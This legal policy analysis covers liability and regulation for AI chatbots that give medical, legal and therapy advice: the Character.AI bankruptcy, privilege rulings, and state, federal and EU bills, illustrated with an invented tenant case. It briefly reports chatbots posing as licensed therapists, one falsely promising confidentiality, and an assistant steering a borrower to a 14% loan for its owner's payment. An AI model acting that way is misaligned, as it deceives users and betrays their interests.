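Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. Prescription drugs are an exception in most American states. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug company meets its duty by warning the doctor, who decides whether the drug suits the patient and explains the risks. If the company tells doctors that a drug is dangerous with alcohol and a doctor forgets to tell her patient, the patient can sue the doctor but usually not the company.

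AI developers could ask for similar treatment when they sell a tool to clinicians. If a developer warned a hospital that its tool was unreliable for patients with kidney disease, and a doctor followed the tool's advice for such a patient anyway, the developer would argue that the doctor was in the best position to prevent the injury. This argument depends on doctors catching the tool's errors, which the clinicians in Nairobi often didn't do. It is weaker if the developer knows its warnings don't work.

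The rule does little to protect a company whose chatbot talks directly to patients, since no doctor stands between them. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court declined to apply the rule fully to a contraceptive that the manufacturer had advertised directly to women, reasoning that patients who see such advertising play a larger part in the decision. OpenAI would have even more trouble relying on the rule for ChatGPT than the drug company did, because the women in *Perez* still needed a doctor to get the contraceptive.

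### Deceptive claims about what AI can do

Regulators can use consumer protection law without proving that a professional relationship existed or that anyone was injured. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's and had no lawyers check it. DoNotPay settled, and the final order of February 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order also bars it from claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence.

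An order like this encourages testing, since a company that wants to advertise professional quality has to measure it. But it does little about companies that make no such claim. If DoNotPay had given the same advice under a more modest slogan, the complaint about its marketing would mostly not have applied.

States have similar laws. Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026. One allegation, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*, is that some chatbots gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree. In 2025 the FTC asked Character Technologies and six other companies how they test for harm to children, and in 2026 it sent further demands to AI companies. Such demands let the agency gather evidence and don't mean that it has found a violation.

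### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and emphasises the cost of developing its technology. Lawsuits therefore contributed to the bankruptcy but did not cause it alone.

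A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. When the AI voice company Lovo went bankrupt, a judge paused a suit by voice actors before hearing Lovo's motion to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). Claimants can usually still pursue defendants who aren't bankrupt. In a case unrelated to AI, families accept that they can't keep suing a bankrupt summer camp but want to keep suing its owners, according to The Texas Lawbook. Someone with a claim against Character Technologies might likewise sue its founders or Google, but would have to show that they were responsible too.

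The pause generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its safety laws, so Pennsylvania can still ask a court for an order against false doctors. But a state that wins a financial penalty has to collect it through the bankruptcy.

The company held an auction on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a post on its blog, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month if the judge approves them.

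The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, people injured before the sale will generally have to seek payment from the proceeds, not from the buyer. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. If $15 million were left for ordinary creditors who are owed $60 million, a family with a $2 million claim would get $500,000, unless the company's insurance covered the rest.

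This is the judgment-proof problem in practice. A user can prove negligence and causation and still recover only a fraction of her losses, while the platform continues under a new owner. The states have asked the court to make any buyer remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That condition would protect future users but wouldn't compensate people already injured.

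### Private conversations as an asset

Users' conversations are also part of the sale. Jones reports that when consumer groups tested the site, a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), 42 attorneys general have objected to the sale of conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including those with "therapist" and "physician" characters.

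The company replies that the buyer will keep running the platform and needs the conversations so that users can continue them. It also says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The states doubt that the company can identify all of these minors, because for years it had no adequate age checks and probably recorded many children as adults.

Bankruptcy law gives customers' data special protection if the company promised not to transfer it, but Bot Mutiny points out that Character.AI's policy made no such promise. A doctor who sells her practice can usually pass on her patients' records, but the buyer takes over her duty to keep them confidential. No such professional duty protects Character.AI's users, so their privacy depends mainly on the company's policy, general privacy law and any conditions the judge imposes.

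### Whether conversations with a chatbot are privileged

Privilege, which is separate from the duty of confidentiality, lets people keep certain communications out of court even when the other side wants them. In *United States v. Heppner*, a financier facing fraud charges in New York had used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence and later gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read the documents.

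Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer. Heppner also couldn't expect the conversations to stay confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect them and disclose them to others, including the government. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then have acted like an expert hired by a lawyer.

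Heppner also relied on the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this because Heppner had not acted at his lawyers' direction. The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman representing herself in an employment dispute had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and her former employer wanted to see the material. The judge refused to make her hand it over, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and that using it doesn't disclose anything to the other side.

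The facts help reconcile the decisions. Warner had no lawyer, and the civil rules protect a party's preparation of her own case. Heppner had lawyers, but they hadn't asked for the documents. Together, though, the decisions have the odd result that an ordinary user who asks a chatbot whether she has a case before she finds a lawyer may be creating evidence for her opponent. If she asked a lawyer the same question, it would be privileged even if she never hired him.

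Federal courts recognise a privilege for patients' conversations with human psychotherapists, but generally not with other doctors. The Supreme Court established the psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), stressing that patients need confidence and trust to speak freely. Someone could make the same argument for a chatbot therapist, though Rakoff's reasoning suggests that judges would also ask whether a licensed human was involved.

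### Questions that remain open

No American court appears to have held that a chatbot's owner is a fiduciary of its users. Athni mentions a debate among scholars over whether systems with "no fiduciary duty or accountability" should do a doctor's job at all. In *Heppner*, Rakoff contrasted Claude with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and can face discipline, which hints that Claude owes no such duties. But he was ruling on privilege, and nobody had asked him whether Anthropic owed its users loyalty.

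Etkin and Joralemon note that no court has defined how a reasonable AI system should behave, so the competing standards of care that Abbott and Choi propose remain untested. A jury in one of the suits against OpenAI could be the first to compare a chatbot's advice with a doctor's, if the case doesn't settle. Appeals courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's answer is speech, whether it is a product or whether Section 230 covers it.

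The suits filed so far are unlikely to settle the fiduciary question, because someone who has had a blood clot or lost a child can sue for negligence without claiming a fiduciary duty. A fiduciary claim would matter most to someone like the borrower whose assistant recommended a 14% loan because the lender was paying the assistant's owner. She could demand the owner's profit without proving that the advice was careless, but she would first have to find out about the payment.

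## Bills, statutes and proposals for duties on AI deployers

Legislators can create duties without waiting for the courts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states in 2026. The table compares the main designs, including two versions of the same New York bill.

| Design | Who is covered | What it requires | Does a disclaimer help? | Who can sue | Status in early December 2026 |
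|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S7263, original text | Companies and public bodies that run chatbots | No "substantive" advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | No | Anyone harmed | Replaced in May 2026 |
| New York S7263, amended text | Companies that run chatbots | No knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional | No | State attorney general | Not passed |
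| State bans on AI therapy | Companies; often therapists too | In most, a licensed person must provide the therapy | In Colorado, for some self-help tools | State officials; in some states, users too | Seven states; Rhode Island's starts in January 2027 |
| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers | No wording that implies a health licence | Not mentioned | Licensing boards | In force |
| RISE Act (US Congress) | Developers whose systems professionals use | Publishing details of the model in return for immunity | Disclosure to professionals helps earn the immunity | Clients can sue the professional | Not passed |
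| AI LEAD Act (US Congress) | Developers and some deployers | Reasonable design and adequate warnings | A waiver doesn't; a good warning might | Injured people; state and federal attorneys general | Not passed |
| North Carolina S624 | Chatbot platforms | Loyalty to users; a licence for health chatbots | Not by itself | Users and the attorney general | Not passed |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Compensation for injuries that defects cause | No | Injured people | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

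An invented case helps compare them. A small company offers a free legal chatbot that runs on a large developer's model. A tenant in New York uploads court papers from her landlord, who wants to evict her over $3,000 in unpaid rent. The chatbot correctly tells her that the broken heating in her flat may give her a defence, but it also says she has 30 days to answer, when New York law allows only ten. She misses the deadline, the landlord wins by default, and losing the flat costs her $4,000.

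Suppose 1,000 tenants in her position use the chatbot and 750 answer in time, compared with 600 who would have done so without it. Of the 250 who miss the deadline, 40 would have met it if they had not seen the wrong date. Requiring the company to correct the date would raise the number who answer in time to 790. Requiring it to withdraw the chatbot would let those 40 tenants meet the deadline, but 190 others would then miss it.

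### New York's S7263

The original text of *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025) put the duty on a chatbot's "proprietor", meaning any person, business or public body that owns, operates or deploys it. It excluded developers that only license their technology to a proprietor. The small company would therefore be liable to the tenant, but the developer whose model produced the wrong date would not.

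Oliver Roberts, the lawyer who doubted that OpenAI's terms would be enough to protect it, criticises this exclusion in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) for exempting the company that often controls the model's training and safety measures. He gives ChatGPT as an example of an exempt system, which is only partly right. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it would be the proprietor of that product. The exclusion would protect OpenAI only when another company built a product on its models.

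Making the deployer responsible makes some sense, because the small company chose to offer legal help and could have checked the chatbot's dates against the court's rules. But the company may not have the money to pay damages, and the original text gave the tenant no claim against anyone else.

The bill's central clause barred a proprietor from letting a chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. It covered law and a list of other licensed professions, including medicine, pharmacy, psychology and engineering. Financial advisers were not on the list, so the bill would not have covered a chatbot's pension recommendations.

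The bill did not define "substantive". Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* predicts that courts would find it hard to separate general information from professional guidance. Roberts adds that a company could be liable even if its chatbot never claimed to have a licence and told everyone it was software.

The objection that the bill would reach ordinary information is partly overstated, because New York already lets people without a licence publish general legal information, as Norman Dacey did in his book on probate. A chatbot could probably still have told the tenant that people in her position have ten days to answer. Reading her papers and telling her to raise the heating problem as a defence looks much more like practising law, and it is also the help she would find hardest to get from a website.

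Under the disclaimer clause, a proprietor couldn't escape liability "merely" by telling users that they were talking to a machine. This seems right for the tenant, who knew she was using software. The wrong date harmed her, and a notice that she was talking to a chatbot wouldn't have corrected it.

Finally, the bill let anyone harmed sue for actual damages, and recover legal fees only if the violation was wilful. The tenant would have to prove that answering in time would have let her keep the flat, and a lawyer could cost more than the $4,000 she lost. She might be able to sue without one in small claims court, but many people wouldn't try. California's companion chatbot law deals with small claims better. According to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* (2026), it lets users recover at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees when operators break its rules on disclosure, safety or reporting.

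### The argument over the New York bill

The bill's sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, argues that the law should treat chatbots like people. A person who pretends to be a doctor and gives advice that makes someone ill can face criminal charges. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) says the same standard should apply to a chatbot that invents a medical licence. She also says users could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot didn't present it as coming from a licensed professional.

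That fairly described her aim but not the text at the time, which applied whether or not the chatbot pretended to be anyone. A better argument for the original bill than impersonation was that it would have given people injured by bad advice a clear right to compensation, without a long dispute over whether a professional relationship existed.

Its main weakness is that it treated good and bad advice alike. If the chatbot had given the tenant the right date and a well-drafted answer, the company would still have broken the law, although she would have had no damages to claim. Checking the date would reduce the company's risk of paying damages but would not make the service legal. A cautious company would stop giving personal legal advice. Roberts expects this to hurt self-represented people most, because they already struggle to find affordable help. On the invented figures, tenants as a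 group would be worse off unless general information helped them nearly as much as personal advice.

The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), but asked legislators to proceed profession by profession, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most directly at risk. The committee thought the broad version could be hard to enforce and could discourage legitimate uses of AI. Lawyers stand to gain from a ban on automated legal advice, so their doubts about the bill's breadth deserve some weight.

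### What the amendment changed

Legislators rewrote the bill's central clause in May 2026. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), bars an "operator" from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious member of a covered profession in a way that would break the licensing laws if a person did it. Operators can't escape liability by saying that the chatbot isn't human, but they aren't liable if a user deliberately bypasses their safeguards.

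The amendment also removed the private right to sue, including the clause that let injured people claim damages, though the bill's title still refers to "liability for damages". The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and would run a website for complaints.

This is close to the law against false representation that Roberts had recommended, except that it keeps the exclusion for developers. It goes further than the original by covering an operator's affiliates and beneficial owners, which could help the state collect a penalty when the company running the chatbot has few assets.

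The tenant would gain little from the amended bill. Her chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer, so the company could keep giving her the wrong date without breaking this law. If it had claimed to be one, the state could penalise the company, but the tenant would need some other legal basis to recover her $4,000. But the company would have no reason to withdraw the service, so it would still help the 190 tenants answer in time.

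According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the Senate returned the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, much as it had in June 2025. The Assembly's version had become ready for a vote four days earlier. Lawmakers then went home, and neither chamber appears to have passed the bill since. It will lapse when the two-year session ends this month, so its supporters would have to introduce it again in January.

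New York did enact a different chatbot law in October. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that it bans a dozen "unsafe" features when companion chatbots talk to under-18s. The attorney general will enforce it from 1 January. The law gives no new rights to an adult who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice.

### Laws against implying a licence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) was narrow from the start. It extends the state's existing bans on false health titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids wording in advertising or in the system's answers that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Licensing boards can ask a court to stop violations, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

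California's law would clearly cover a character like Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist on Character.AI. Unlike New York's bill, it also applies to developers, so a board could pursue the company that trained the model as well as the one that put it in an app.

Similar rules are spreading through state laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve states' laws and finds that bans on misrepresenting licensed services are among the common themes, along with telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors and responding to crises.

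AB 489 covers only the health professions, but a state could easily write an equivalent for lawyers. Such a law might help a tenant who trusted a chatbot more because it called itself an attorney, though it wouldn't help one who got a wrong date from a chatbot that called itself a housing assistant. These laws are still worth having because they are easy to obey and let useful services continue.

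### State bans on AI therapy

Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Illinois and Nevada did so in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026. Perkins Coie notes that the American Psychological Association had warned about chatbots that pose as therapists and reinforce users' thinking when they should challenge it. The association feared that vulnerable people could harm themselves or others.

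Laws described as "bans" on AI therapy prohibit quite different things. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments or prepare notes, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients. The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Tennessee's law, which is much closer to AB 489, forbids AI systems that advertise or present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

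The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) also forbids a company to suggest that conversations with its AI are as confidential as those with a therapist. That would cover the Character.AI therapist character that promised to keep everything "just between you and me". But Colorado exempts journaling, coaching and other self-help tools if they don't diagnose or treat disorders and clearly state that they don't replace clinical care. Such a disclaimer is no defence under the New York bill.

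Vermont's law gives injured people more help. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), a company that offers AI therapy without a mental health professional violates the state's consumer protection law, so both users and the attorney general can sue. The act allows approved research, and it lets professionals recommend software that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised if they review and approve the services. This is a sensible way to keep a ban from blocking a product that later proves effective.

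Other states have preferred disclosure. Utah allows therapy chatbots that make the required disclosures, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

These laws are too recent for anyone to know whether they help. Because they took effect at different times, researchers could eventually compare states with and without them, as they did with damage caps. But the comparison may show little, because many people discuss their problems with general assistants. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and the owner of a general assistant could argue that its product qualifies. A ban could then shut down specialist apps while their users moved to ChatGPT.

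The tenant might also tell the chatbot that she can't sleep for worry. In Illinois, a company that marketed the chatbot as therapy would be breaking the law, but a company whose housing chatbot replied sympathetically probably wouldn't be. These acts don't cover her legal problem. A similar ban for law would reserve personal legal advice for lawyers, as most states already do for human advisers. She would then avoid getting the wrong date from a chatbot, but would have to deal with the landlord's papers without help.

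### The RISE and AI LEAD Acts

Two bills in Congress would divide liability in nearly opposite ways. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one of them, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, in June 2025. Under the bill, doctors, lawyers and financial advisers who use AI in their work would keep the legal duty to check its output and stand behind their advice, according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025).

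In return for disclosure, the developer would be immune from civil liability for the system's errors in that work. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the main conditions. The developer must publish a model card, which describes the system and its tested performance, and a model specification, which sets out how the system should behave. The developer may leave out some trade secrets if it justifies doing so. It must also tell professionals about the system's limits and how it tends to fail.

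Like the learned intermediary rule for prescription drugs, the bill relies on the professional to catch mistakes. A housing lawyer would probably notice the wrong date, because she deals with that deadline every week, but a doctor could miss a subtle diagnostic error. Disclosure doesn't solve this, because a developer could publish an accurate 10% error rate and still leave each busy doctor to work out which answers are wrong.

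The RISE Act would also weaken the developer's incentive to improve its model. Suppose a fault costs clients $10 million a year and the developer could fix it for $1 million. Any liability would be spread across the professionals in thousands of offices who use the model, none of whom could repair it. They could refuse to buy the model, but only if they could trace the losses to the fault.

The tenant consulted no professional, so the RISE Act wouldn't give the developer immunity against her, and she would keep whatever claims she has now. If a legal aid lawyer had used the same chatbot and repeated the wrong date, the tenant could sue the lawyer for malpractice, but not the developer if the developer had met the Act's conditions. The lawyer would probably have insurance to cover her claim. However, this puts the risk on an overworked lawyer, who may stop using AI and see fewer tenants. By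 April 2026, the bill had no co-sponsors and had seen no action since its introduction, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025).

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to make users give up these rights.

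The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which is one of the questions *Garcia* left open. It wouldn't settle whether the First Amendment protects the chatbot's answers, because Congress can't override the Constitution. The bill's definition of harm includes financial losses, which matters a great deal for legal and financial advice because ordinary product liability law usually deals with injuries and damaged property.

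To win, the tenant would need to show that the product was defective, not only that its answer was wrong. She could argue that a reasonable design would look up court deadlines instead of relying on what the model learned in training. The developer would reply that it sold a general model and that the small company should have added the lookup. The company would reply that it had barely changed the model. A judge would have to decide whether turning a general model into a legal adviser is a substantial change. If the tenant got past that dispute, the AI LEAD Act would give her a better chance of compensation than any other American bill discussed here, and it would push companies to correct the deadline without banning the service.

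Both bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January unless the current one passes them first. Federal policy could also weaken state laws in the meantime. AGG reports that a December 2025 executive order called for a uniform national policy on AI and set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

### Bills with a duty of loyalty

Some legislators have tried to write scholars' arguments for a duty of loyalty into law. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, closely followed Jack Balkin's idea of treating online services as "information fiduciaries". It would have placed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on services that hold people's data, but it never passed.

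North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, filed in 2025, would prohibit platforms from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. It would also require a state licence for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. The bill appears to have stayed in committee.

The North Carolina bill's duty of loyalty is weaker than the one investment advisers owe. Advisers must put the client's interests first, whereas a platform under the bill would only have to avoid significant conflicts. Suppose the tenant's chatbot recommends a lender that could cover her rent arrears, and the lender pays the company $50 for each borrower. An investment adviser would at least have to disclose the payment fully and get her informed consent. Under the bill, a court would first have to decide whether the $50 created a significant conflict. The answer might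 depend on how bad the loan was, which would require the kind of proof that a strict duty of loyalty is supposed to make unnecessary.

The duty could still help her in ways the other designs don't. She has told the chatbot that she is behind on her rent and fighting her landlord, and companies that screen tenants for landlords would pay for that information. A loyalty rule would forbid the sale even if the terms of use allowed it. But an honest mistake about the deadline is not disloyal, so the duty wouldn't get her compensation for losing the flat.

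### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries had to write it into national law by that date. It covers AI systems whether they run on the user's device or over the internet, and it also covers companies that offer free chatbots as part of their business.

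Injured people have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable. That could include a developer whose model runs inside another company's app, whereas New York's bill would exempt such a developer.

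Existing chatbots may move from the 1985 rules to the new directive, which treats a product as new once a company substantially modifies it through an update.

But the directive would do very little for our tenant if she lived in Madrid. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It covers financial losses, such as the cost of finding another flat, only if they follow from one of those harms. Someone who had a seizure after a chatbot gave her a dangerous tapering schedule would have a much more promising claim.

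Even she might face an argument about what counts as the product. According to the directive's introduction, information is not a product, so the contents of an e-book, for example, don't create liability. A company could compare its chatbot's answers to an e-book, while the claimant would say that the defect lies in the software that produced them. American courts have had almost the same dispute over mushroom guides and aeronautical charts, and the directive doesn't clearly settle it for advice.

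A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped the tenant more. It would have applied to fault-based claims under each country's law, including claims for financial losses where that law allows them. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did or failed to do, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission, which had proposed the directive, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it foresaw no agreement. A European tenant given a wrong date therefore has to rely on national contract and negligence law, which varies by country.

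### Licensing the system

In a 2025 *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. An AI system would have to pass examinations, work under supervision before practising more independently, and renew its licence periodically. For AI that does many of a clinician's tasks, they think licensing is a better fit than medical device regulation, which usually approves a device for a defined use.

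Utah's prescription trial already works somewhat like supervised practice, and the proposal would extend this to more kinds of medical work. Renewal would matter more for AI than for people, because a company can replace the model behind a product overnight.

The same design could work for eviction cases. If a system answered 300 realistic questions about deadlines without a mistake, a regulator could be reasonably confident that its error rate was below 1%. Legal aid lawyers could then check its first few hundred real answers. New York doubled the deadline from five days to ten in 2019, so the licence would also need to require a new test whenever the law changed. This testing would very probably have caught the error in the answer the tenant received before she saw it. On the invented figures, it could bring the number of tenants who answer in time to 790, which no ban or impersonation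 law could do.

The main difficulty with requiring approval is its cost. If approval cost $200,000, a large developer with ten million users would pay two cents per user, but the small company would pay $200 for each of its 1,000 tenants. It would close the free chatbot or never launch it. A state could avoid this by paying for the tests itself or by letting small companies use a model that had already passed. The state would also have to decide what unlicensed general assistants may tell tenants in the meantime, the same problem New York had with the word "substantive".

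A licence also wouldn't compensate a tenant who received one of the remaining wrong answers. The tenant would still need a right to sue, and the company might argue that the licence proved it had been careful. Legislators would have to say whether holding a licence was a defence.

### Licensing the engineers

Chinmayi Sharma doubted that a new standard of care would change much by itself. Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) proposes requiring engineers to have a licence to develop commercial AI products. The profession would set technical standards for different uses and discipline its own members, as doctors and lawyers do. Engineers would have to put their duty to the public before their employer's wishes.

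Licensing engineers is appealing because it works before a product exists. An engineer told to launch a legal chatbot without checking the deadlines it gives could refuse, and her employer couldn't replace her with someone who had no licence to lose. Professional standards might also spread good methods to companies that are never sued, much as a national standard of care may have helped doctors learn better treatments.

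Experience with other professions gives reasons for caution. The studies of licensing found the clearest benefits where practitioners lacked basic training, which is not usually the problem at leading AI developers. A profession that writes its own standards may also require only what its members already do, or make entry harder than safety requires. Harder entry would most affect small companies and volunteers who release free models.

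It is also unclear whom the tenant would hold responsible. The small company may have had one engineer, and if she launched the chatbot without testing it, she would be an obvious person to sue for malpractice. She might have spent a day checking its dates against the court's website if she had known that her licence depended on it. Hundreds of people built the large developer's model, and probably none of them was thinking about New York housing law when they trained it.
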